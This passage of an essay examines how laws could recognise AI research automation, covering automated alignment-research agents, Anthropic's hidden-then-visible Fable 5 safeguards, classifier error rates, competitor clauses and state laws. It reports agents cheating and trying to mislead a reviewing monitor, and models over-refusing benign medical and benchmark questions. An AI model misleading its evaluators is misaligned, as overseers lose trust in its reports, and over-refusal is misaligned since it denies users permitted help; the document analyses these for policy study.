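In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar loop to make models safer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

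The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the team collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore read it as support for having people choose the tests and agents search for methods.

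The methods are much like those of any other post-training research. For power seeking, for instance, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference optimization, a standard technique in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The same agents could have tried to make the model more capable if they had been given mathematics tests instead of safety tests. Zhang and colleagues went in the other direction, from capability to safety, when they tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false statements by models.

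A ban on AI research automation would stop the work on these ten faults unless it exempted safety research. An inspector applying the exemption would have to ask what each project was for, since the method would not show whether it was safety research. Even a truthful answer could be ambiguous, because a model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell.

### Rules that attach to the trained model

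A trained model is much easier to recognize than any of these products. It is a file of billions of numbers, and anyone with access can test what it does. The developer has access throughout training, but outsiders normally have to wait for the release, by which time the company may already be using the model internally. Anthropic's chart of code output, for example, marks staff access to Claude Mythos Preview separately, before its release. A company can therefore use a model to help build its successor before any outsider has examined it.

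The file also contains no reliable record of how the developer made it. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developer intends. Working as an agent, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a safety audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Someone who tested both models would learn how each behaved but would have no sound way to infer that an agent had prepared the training data for one of them.

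A legislator who fears dangerous models can regulate the models themselves, for example by requiring tests before release or before extensive internal use. An AI-built model would face the same tests as one that people had built by hand, so nobody would have to sort coding sessions or consider User A's payment records or User C's library. Where the harm comes from using a finished model, the case for this approach is convincing, and it is no great obstacle that the earlier work can't be seen.

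The reply is weaker when the concern is the research process itself. Toner and colleagues worry that people will understand less of AI research and have less time to react to it. A test of the finished model comes after both losses, and after the company has learned which methods work. Each experiment on the ten faults needed one chip for half an hour, far too little to draw attention under a rule written for frontier training runs, yet the methods worked on larger models. A better harness may never trigger such a rule, because it involves no new model.

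The duty could instead begin when a developer starts a large training run. This would give regulators more time if they knew about the run, but many of the insights behind it would already exist and could have spread to other companies.

Regulators could also require anyone who trains a sufficiently large model to keep records of the research behind it. Automated research is well suited to this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's line of descent. In the work on alignment failures, every agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The team still flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposals for cheating, including 8 in which an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer. Complete records could nevertheless show how much of the work AI had done, which an inspector could not determine from the model alone. But the inspector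 would depend on the developer to keep the records honestly and hand them over.

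## Recognizing it from what users ask, as Anthropic tried with Claude Fable 5

An inspector has to rely on a developer's records, but the company that supplies a coding agent sees every request before the model answers it. If requests for AI research differ enough from other requests, the supplier can refuse them. The fourth premise of the inseparability argument is that they don't, because users' purposes are mixed or hidden. Anthropic tested this in practice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against using it to develop frontier models.

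Fable 5 runs on the same trained model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. When one of these classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. This is called a fallback. Anthropic initially treated frontier model development differently.

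### The hidden limits and their reversal

Anthropic described the safeguard on 9 June in a short passage of the 319-page system card. It has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the original. In it, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at frontier model development, and that users would not be told. To weaken the answers, Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

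Anthropic gave several reasons. Recent models could speed up their own development, and Anthropic feared helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from building competing models, but a contract is least likely to stop companies that are willing to break it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

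These reasons don't all apply to the same users. The worry about the pace of AI progress applies to anyone who advances the frontier. The contract applies to any competitor, even one far behind. The argument about chips could apply to an engineer who has never trained a language model.

AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected some of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use the model for its own frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that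 people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

Neyshabur's complaint is most relevant to whether AI research can be told apart from other work by what users ask. A cancer laboratory that trains a large model on medical images may need the same software as a frontier developer to spread the calculation over many machines. If the laboratory asks for help repairing that software, its request may not mention medicine.

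In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it had not built a similar classifier for AI research. Secrecy also makes mistakes more harmful. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that a user who is mistakenly refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who receives a quietly weakened answer cannot know that anything has gone wrong. Outsiders could not have measured the error rate either, because a poor answer might have come from the safeguard or from an ordinary failure of the model.

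Anthropic announced late on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the model's API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic also explained its original decision to hide the safeguard, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said a hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

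Anthropic's original plan would have interfered with fewer requests than a broader visible classifier, if the hidden limits really affected only 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic also had no obligation to offer customers its best model for every task, and Opus 4.8 remained available, but this supports the revised policy better than the original. After a visible fallback, the user knows the answer comes from Opus 4.8, while under the hidden policy they would have relied on a weakened answer, believing it was Fable 5's best. The secrecy could also affect people whose requests Anthropic never touched, since anyone working on machine learning might suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd.

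Lambert wrote in an update that the change addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether. A legislator would also have to choose between visibility and precision. A legal control would probably have to be visible, because people cannot contest a decision they don't know about. The low error rate Anthropic expected of a hidden safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how accurate such a control could be.

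Outsiders had little time to try the revised safeguard. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models because Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards could reportedly be bypassed, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced the model's return on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

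### What the category names and what it leaves out

In the revised system card, Anthropic gives three examples of frontier model development: building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure, and designing machine-learning accelerators (chips specialized for AI). Anthropic also replaced its 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

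Anthropic has since changed its description of what it blocks. In October 2026, its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, listed distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Pretraining pipelines were no longer on the list, but Anthropic may still block requests about them because it presents the items only as examples. Adding kernels fits the national-security reason better than the worry about AI speeding up its own development.

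The definition for API customers is broader. By late November, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* described the category, labelled "frontier_llm", as requests that could help develop competing AI models. Almost any programming help could do that, including fixing a broken access key. The help page's list of technical tasks is much easier to apply and probably gives a better idea of what a classifier can recognize.

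Both lists of examples leave out most of the work of AI research, including building reinforcement learning environments, writing examples of good answers, evaluating models, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The four staff sessions from Anthropic's system card would probably all fall outside the category, as would User B's small model and User D's self-improving complaints agent. Whether User C's graphics-chip library falls inside it might depend on which chips the library supports.

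Few people outside frontier developers organize training across very large clusters or design AI chips, so focusing the safeguard on those tasks makes it more practical because it affects few legitimate users. If it also covered experiment code or datasets, it would affect every machine-learning team.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier model development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. mkotlikov adds that training code isn't labeled with the project's scale.

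This is convincing for an isolated piece of code, but a classifier often has more context. According to Anthropic, its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. In an agent's session, that might include a configuration file that lists thousands of chips, which would be good evidence of scale. Checking all this material also creates a new source of error, because text the user did not write can trigger a block. A student who asks for a summary of a public training library could set off the classifier without intending to train anything.

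### Rare targets and wrong flags

In this invented example, customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 300 seek help with frontier model development. The classifier catches 90% of these, so it flags 270 correctly and misses 30. The number of false flags depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,700 requests.

| | Wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests | Wrongly flags 0.01% of other requests |
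|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 270 | 270 |
| Wrong flags | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 73% |
| Average risk for a legitimate request | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Few legitimate requests are flagged in either case. Even in the first column, where nearly four in five flags are mistakes, 999 of every 1,000 legitimate requests go through. But the mistakes are not spread evenly across users, because a classifier trained to detect distributed training is much more likely to misjudge a university's training script than a recipe or a payroll query.

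Suppose also that 10,000 of the million requests come from legitimate machine-learning researchers, and that these requests receive nine-tenths of the wrong flags. At the higher error rate, about 900 of the researchers' requests are wrongly flagged, or 9%. About 100 of the nearly 990,000 requests from everyone else are wrongly flagged, or roughly 1 in 10,000. At the lower error rate, the shares fall to 0.9% for researchers and about 1 in 100,000 for everyone else.

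Even a 0.9% rate of wrong flags can matter to someone using an agent, because one session may involve dozens of requests. If the errors were independent, a researcher's session of 20 requests would have about a 17% chance of at least one wrong flag at that rate and an 85% chance at the higher rate. Real errors would probably cluster, so some projects would be wrongly flagged often and others rarely or never.

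Anthropic's original estimate of 0.03% also comes to 300 requests per million, but that is the share of traffic the safeguard would affect, mistakes included, not the share that came from frontier developers. If the estimate was accurate, the safeguard would have wrongly affected at most 3 requests in 10,000, which is reassuring for ordinary customers. But the estimate doesn't show how many interventions would have been correct.

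The safeguard could have had a considerable effect on a few organizations even though the rate was negligible across the whole service. If all the affected traffic came from the estimated 0.1% of organizations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. The actual share may have been much lower, since companies that develop AI probably use Claude more than most customers.

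How much a wrong flag affects the user depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model normally answers instead, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back, so one wrong flag can affect the rest of a session. On the API, the request fails unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic says it also charges for requests in the frontier category that it blocks before producing any output, so a researcher flagged by mistake still pays. It says the charge discourages attempts to get around the safeguards at scale.

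### What Anthropic achieved in biology

Anthropic has published more about its biology classifier, which initially had a far broader target. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It judged that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

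This led to many mistakes. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on 10 June, though Fable 5 answered it normally a day later. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run before Anthropic's main revision, in which the model's refusal rate ranged from 8.0% to 99.4% across eight sets of medical questions.

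The highest refusal rate came on RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of its 1,122 cases, while three other models, including two earlier Claude models, refused none. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused cases in more neutral wording, about 91% still failed. The mistaken refusals also varied by subject. On a set of questions modelled on American medical licensing exams, 92% of the refusals were in the basic science part, which made up only 45% of the questions the model answered. The classifier evidently had trouble telling dangerous biological research apart from basic medical science.

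Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to allow and block. The new rules described harmless uses in detail. Staff asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training examples based on the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve either good or harmful ends. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

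That is a large improvement, though only Anthropic has measured it. For every 1,000 biology fallbacks under the old classifier, there would be about 150 under the new one. But the figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining 150 are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the classifier misses.

The improvement was greatest for everyday health questions, lessons and clinical work. Fable 5 was still of little use to drug developers and professional biologists, because the classifier still blocked work such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic notes that dangerous and beneficial research can involve the same steps, as when scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine. It plans to give professionals access through vetting programmes instead of relying only on a better classifier.

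The biology case suggests that better rules and training examples might get a classifier for frontier model development to treat summarizing a training library or fixing a small model's script as harmless, as they did with interpreting a blood test. They would probably help less with a university that trains models across several hundred chips, because its requests may resemble a frontier developer's as closely as a vaccine researcher's resemble a weapon maker's.

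### Claims about false positives

Anthropic's other evidence about frontier model development comes from its billing policy. The company charges for blocked requests in biology, distillation and frontier model development. On its help page, it explained that these were the categories where its "false positive rates are lowest" as of September 2026. Its developer documentation also cited low volumes of false positives in these categories, but warned that harmless machine-learning work could trigger the frontier model development category.

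A poor classifier can still flag few requests if few come near its target. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the classifier flags, can also be low while most flags are mistakes, as the first column of the illustration shows. Anthropic gives neither the rates nor the share of flags that are correct. Its statements therefore don't establish that a blocked customer was probably doing frontier model development, though they do support the view that few customers are wrongly blocked in the frontier category.

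The number of false positives also depends on what Anthropic counts as one. In its account of the biology revision, a false positive is a block on material outside the category's intended scope. A drug developer may consider a block on her work a mistake, but Anthropic intends to block dual-use research, so it would presumably not count this as a false positive. A block on an academic group that builds distributed training software could also go uncounted, because the classifier would have correctly recognized a listed task, even though the group had no plans to build a frontier model.

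Independent testers have shown that Fable 5's safeguards as a whole interfere with AI evaluation, which is part of AI research. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several attempts to measure the model in June. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The organizers of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agentic tasks, counted refusals on about 35%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, also found that blocks were concentrated in science. The classifiers blocked 43 of its 120 exam questions, all in biology, chemistry or medicine, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

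Later results come closer to machine-learning research. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can act as simulated environments. Fable 5 refused 1,309 of the benchmark's items, about 80%, and Fable 5.1 refused about 41%. Such rates would make most research with the model impractical. But the API attributed all but 12 of Fable 5's refusals, and all but 7 of Fable 5.1's, to cybersecurity, so the frontier category could have caused few of them.

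*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) illustrates how mistaken blocks can affect research. The study compares how well models infer rules from examples with the best mathematically possible performance. Safety classifiers blocked some of its harmless prompts to Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered those instead. The combined system still reached 92% accuracy, equal to the best result in the study, while Opus 4.8 alone reached 74%. Claude Opus 5, however, refused all 27 prompts in a pilot test, even after the researchers explained that they were running a benchmark. A fallback model can make occasional mistaken blocks tolerable, but researchers can't use it to measure a model that never answers.

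None of these results includes an error rate for the frontier category. Outsiders could measure how often the classifier wrongly flags legitimate work by submitting a varied set of machine-learning tasks and recording the category the API gives for each refusal. Measuring how much frontier development it misses would be harder, because only the customers know for certain what they are building, and those breaking their contracts have a strong reason to hide it.

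### Extending the category to the rest of AI research

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a company can identify a few tasks close to frontier model development and screen for them without disrupting most customers. This weakens the claim that nothing in users' requests distinguishes automated AI research from ordinary use. The evidence that the screening works is much weaker, because Anthropic has not published how many of the targeted requests it catches or whether the safeguard has slowed any competitor.

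The experience also reveals little about AI research automation in general, because the category doesn't cover most of it. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes an example. After a contest in extracting skills from text, the organizers gave Fable 5 the participants' starter kit and let it work unattended on one small computer. It combined several ways of representing the text, used a large model to grade examples, trained a smaller model on those grades and repeatedly tested the results. Its score on the validation data rose from 0.64 to about 0.82. The run ended when the computer ran out of memory as the agent tried to load another large model.

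The organizers considered the work competent but unoriginal. Still, it was automated machine-learning research from start to finish, and an agent working on post-training for a frontier model could take similar steps. To stop that agent based on its requests, Anthropic would have to add such experiments to the category, which would then also cover the contest entry.

Widening the category could even make the classifier look better. Suppose the rule in the illustration covers all machine-learning research, so that the 10,000 requests from legitimate researchers join the original 300 as targets. If the classifier still catches 90% of its targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, it makes about 9,270 correct flags and 990 wrong ones. The share of correct flags rises from 21% to about 90%. But about 9,000 of those correct flags are on requests from researchers the original category was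 meant to exclude. Improving the classifier would not help them, because the rule itself wrongly covers their requests.

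## Recognizing it by who is doing it and for what purpose

A university and a frontier developer may ask Claude the same question about the same training software, and even an excellent classifier that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. They differ in who they are and what they intend to build. The fourth premise of the inseparability argument is that such facts are too mixed or too well hidden to distinguish automated AI research from ordinary use. But AI companies have had rules about their customers' purposes for years, and some American states have begun to regulate AI developers by size.

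### What counts as competing

The main suppliers all restrict using their models to build other models, but the restrictions differ in scope. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". This covers any help with a competing product, from producing training data to fixing a login page.

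The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers is narrower. It restricts the use of output to develop AI models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services", and OpenAI's general terms contained a similar ban in July 2026. A company could use OpenAI's models to build a rival code editor without breaching this clause, as long as it didn't train a model. But output includes code as well as text, so the clause probably applies to a rival that has an agent repair its training script.

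Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit developing "models that compete with the Services". Google's now-superseded *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited customers from developing "machine learning models or related technology", whether or not they competed with Google's services. Taken literally, that would have ruled out even the hospital's X-ray program.

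Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, has also changed its wording. An older version of xAI's *Terms of Service* barred customers from helping to develop anything "similar to or competitive with any Service". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to train any AI system on output from its Grok models, whether or not that system competes with Grok, unless their order form allows it.

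The table applies these clauses to two cases. It leaves out any restrictions in the suppliers' other policies.

| Clause | A shop trains its own spam filter on the model's answers | A rival developer has the model repair its training code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Google, 2023 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Google, 2026 | Allowed | Forbidden |
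| SpaceXSI, 2026 | Forbidden without permission | Unclear |

A clause that omits the word "competing" covers the shop, but if the word is included, somebody has to decide what competes with a model that can do a little of almost everything. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for classifying, summarizing or searching text, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. Yet the same page opens by prohibiting customers from developing any AI model without written permission, and its list of forbidden uses includes "using Outputs as training targets for models". A shop that has Claude label customer reviews and then trains a small classifier on the labels seems to be doing something Anthropic both permits and forbids.

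A supplier can tolerate this vagueness because it can choose whom to pursue, but a law would need a firmer definition. Competition is also a poor proxy for what worries legislators. A test based on it would cover a start-up with a mediocre general chatbot, but arguably not a government laboratory that builds a dangerous model and never sells it. It would also miss Anthropic's use of its own agents to work on the next Claude, because Anthropic does not compete with itself.

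### Three disputes over access

In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms. WIRED's unnamed sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at coding and creative writing, and to see how it handled prompts about subjects such as self-harm and defamation.

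OpenAI replied that evaluating rival systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic did not dispute this, and said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The companies were talking about different activities, since Anthropic had complained about programming and OpenAI defended testing.

An exception for testing is reasonable, because the public benefits when companies check each other's models. But it is difficult to enforce by reading requests, because a benchmark question that asks for a sorting program looks like a programmer's request for one. Benchmarking is also part of AI research. WIRED's sources said that the comparisons helped OpenAI adjust its own models, so a supplier that permits them is knowingly assisting a competitor's research. One solution would be for the supplier to give evaluators a separate account, declared to be for testing,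 and check that the traffic on it resembles testing.

The next dispute involved Cursor, a code editor that offers its users models from several companies. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that staff at xAI could no longer use Claude through it. The explanation came mainly from xAI co-founder Tony Wu, who told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Unnamed sources also described the block as enforcement of Anthropic's commercial terms.

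Anthropic's clause is about purpose, but if Wu's memo was accurate, the block relied on the employer's identity, which is much easier to establish than what each employee was building. An xAI accountant who used Claude in Cursor to write a spreadsheet script would presumably have lost access along with the researchers.

Even a user's identity can be hard to see when requests pass through an intermediary, because the supplier may know only that they came from the intermediary's account. Suppliers try to solve this by contract. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* applies Anthropic's competitor clause to customers who buy Claude through Amazon. SpaceXSI requires its customers to impose terms on their own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. These provisions extend the suppliers' rules to the intermediary's users, but the supplier still depends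 on the intermediary to know who those users are and to act on that knowledge.

An intermediary can also become a developer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was buying Cursor, and quoted SpaceX as saying that its AI division had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models before then (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

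OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a breach, and praised its team. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, given the record of Musk's companies. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. So OpenAI acted on a prediction about the new owner, and Cursor's users would have lost access under that contract whatever they were working on. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that developers could still have used supported models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

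The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the editor, now called Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the company's more capable Astra models. In return, the agreement included stronger protections governing how SpaceX could use the models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies have given almost no details of these protections, and reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

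The owner OpenAI had distrusted in August was still the owner in December. Better safeguards may have made the difference, or the money may have. Suppliers have commercial reasons both to exclude rivals and to readmit them, so we can't tell from these disputes how well a rule based on purpose would identify the research that legislators fear. The disputes do suggest that companies will act on identity when purpose is hard to prove.

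### Patterns across many accounts

Suppliers can sometimes infer a hidden purpose by examining many accounts together. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to train their own models. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a programmer who uses an agent heavily. Anthropic said one of these requests might look harmless by itself, but the purpose became clear when tens of thousands of variations arrived from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also said it had detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If so, the pattern was visible early enough to act on. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's claim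 about who was behind the accounts.

The case is good evidence that a purpose hidden in each request can still be discovered, but it is less helpful for the rest of AI research. Distillation leaves a pattern because it requires many similar answers, whereas an agent that debugs training software for an afternoon leaves nothing comparable. Ordinary customers also send repetitive requests, for example when a retailer has Claude sort ten million product reviews, but the retailer has no reason to use thousands of false accounts. Much of the evidence against the three developers therefore came from their concealment. The same method would reveal little about a customer who uses one account under its real name and doesn't mention what the code is for.

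### Laws that name the developer

A legislator can avoid questions of purpose by regulating the companies that build frontier models, whatever their staff happen to be doing. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, takes this approach and defines its targets in three steps:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
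- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A bank can easily exceed the revenue threshold, but the law does not affect it unless it also trains a model with that much computation.

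New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on the computing power to train frontier models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, which would have included some distilled models that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses. Later amendments replaced these tests with California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also defines its scope by developer instead of by activity.

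In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball, who later criticized the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies. They write that the computing power used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do, partly because newer models gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer. They add that many of the risks depend on a company's general conduct, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them before release. Financial regulators already impose duties on banks and insurers as institutions, without approving every loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger for regulation.

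An inspector can check a company's spending and revenue in its accounts without reading any agent sessions, which makes these measures much more practical than criteria based on tasks or requests. However, the state laws only partly follow the Carnegie proposal, because they still use training compute to decide whether a company is a frontier developer.

A company threshold also works well for duties that don't require a frontier developer to classify its employees' work, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. It would work badly for a legal limit on AI research automation at frontier developers, because an inspector would still need to know which of User E's agents were doing research and which were fixing the billing system.

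### Research inside the company that owns the model

The most consequential AI research automation probably happens inside frontier developers. They have the most capable models before anyone else, and the chips to test what their agents propose. They also serve these models to themselves, so even perfect controls on customers would not cover this work. When Anthropic's agents work on the next Claude, no outside supplier reads the requests, and neither a competitor clause nor the safeguard on customers' use of Fable 5 applies.

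SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. These duties apply to internal use in general, so a developer does not have to decide which sessions count as research.

A stricter rule would require that decision, but the task differs from a supplier's because the developer already knows who its users are, and AI research is not rare among their sessions. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 40,000 of every 100,000 agent sessions at a frontier developer are AI research. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 38,000 sessions correctly and 600 wrongly, so more than 98% of its flags would be right. With the same error rates but only 100 research sessions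 in 100,000, fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

The 1% error rate is too low, because product engineering at an AI company looks far more like AI research than payroll does. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the other 60,000 sessions, or 12,000 in total, about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. The two weak marks work better together here than either does alone.

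Some of the mistakes would be hard to avoid, because the same piece of work can serve both purposes. An agent that makes Claude respond faster improves a product, but the same speedup may also shorten the training of the next model, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt its tasks a huge number of times. Anthropic classed the session in which Claude changed a kit for building agents as pure engineering, although a better kit could help research agents as well as customers. Anyone writing a rule would have to decide whether such work counts when research is only one of its uses.

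The company's own records offer better evidence than the code. Frontier developers have to divide their chips among projects, so they should know whether a job belonged to an experimental training run or to a service for customers. An auditor could start with those records and read transcripts only where a job's label looked doubtful. But the company chooses the labels, and if research carried a burden that product work did not, managers would have a reason to move borderline projects to a product team. Chip use would be harder to disguise, since a project that trains dozens of small models and never releases them looks little like product maintenance.

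### Who falls outside a developer threshold

Small groups can do useful AI research without training a frontier model. The experiments by Kirgis et al. and Chen et al. needed little money or computing power, and neither project would have made its organizers frontier developers under SB 53. A small company could also discover something important and sell or publish it.

Corporate structure creates other gaps. California's revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid it by moving research to a subsidiary. But an independent contractor's revenue does not count, and the contractor may build training environments or run experiments for a frontier developer without being a frontier developer itself. Cursor, while still a separate company, helped train a model with SpaceX's AI division. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could also train a frontier model and avoid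 the duties reserved for large frontier developers. Anthropic's terms address contractors more directly by also forbidding customers to help others build a competing product. A statute could likewise extend a developer's duties to anyone who works on its training runs.

Methods also spread. Open-source projects have imitated AlphaEvolve, and employees can take unpublished methods to another firm, where a rule that binds only the original developer does not apply.

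Defenders of developer thresholds can reply that a new method has to be tested at scale before it can contribute to a frontier model. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as Anthropic's project on weak supervisors showed, and few organizations have the chips to find out. A small group's discovery would therefore tend to be tested by a large developer, or on chips rented from a cloud company, before it had its greatest effect. An inspector who watches those companies could still see the large experiment, despite missing the original discovery.

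This reply is strong as long as frontier training remains expensive, but it would weaken if AI research automation made training much more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold, and many more organizations could afford to train it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would bring in more universities and ordinary companies. The reply also doesn't cover a better harness, like the one that Zhang and colleagues' agent wrote for itself, because writing one involves no training run for an inspector to notice.

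## Drawing the line by how much the AI does alone and how much it speeds research

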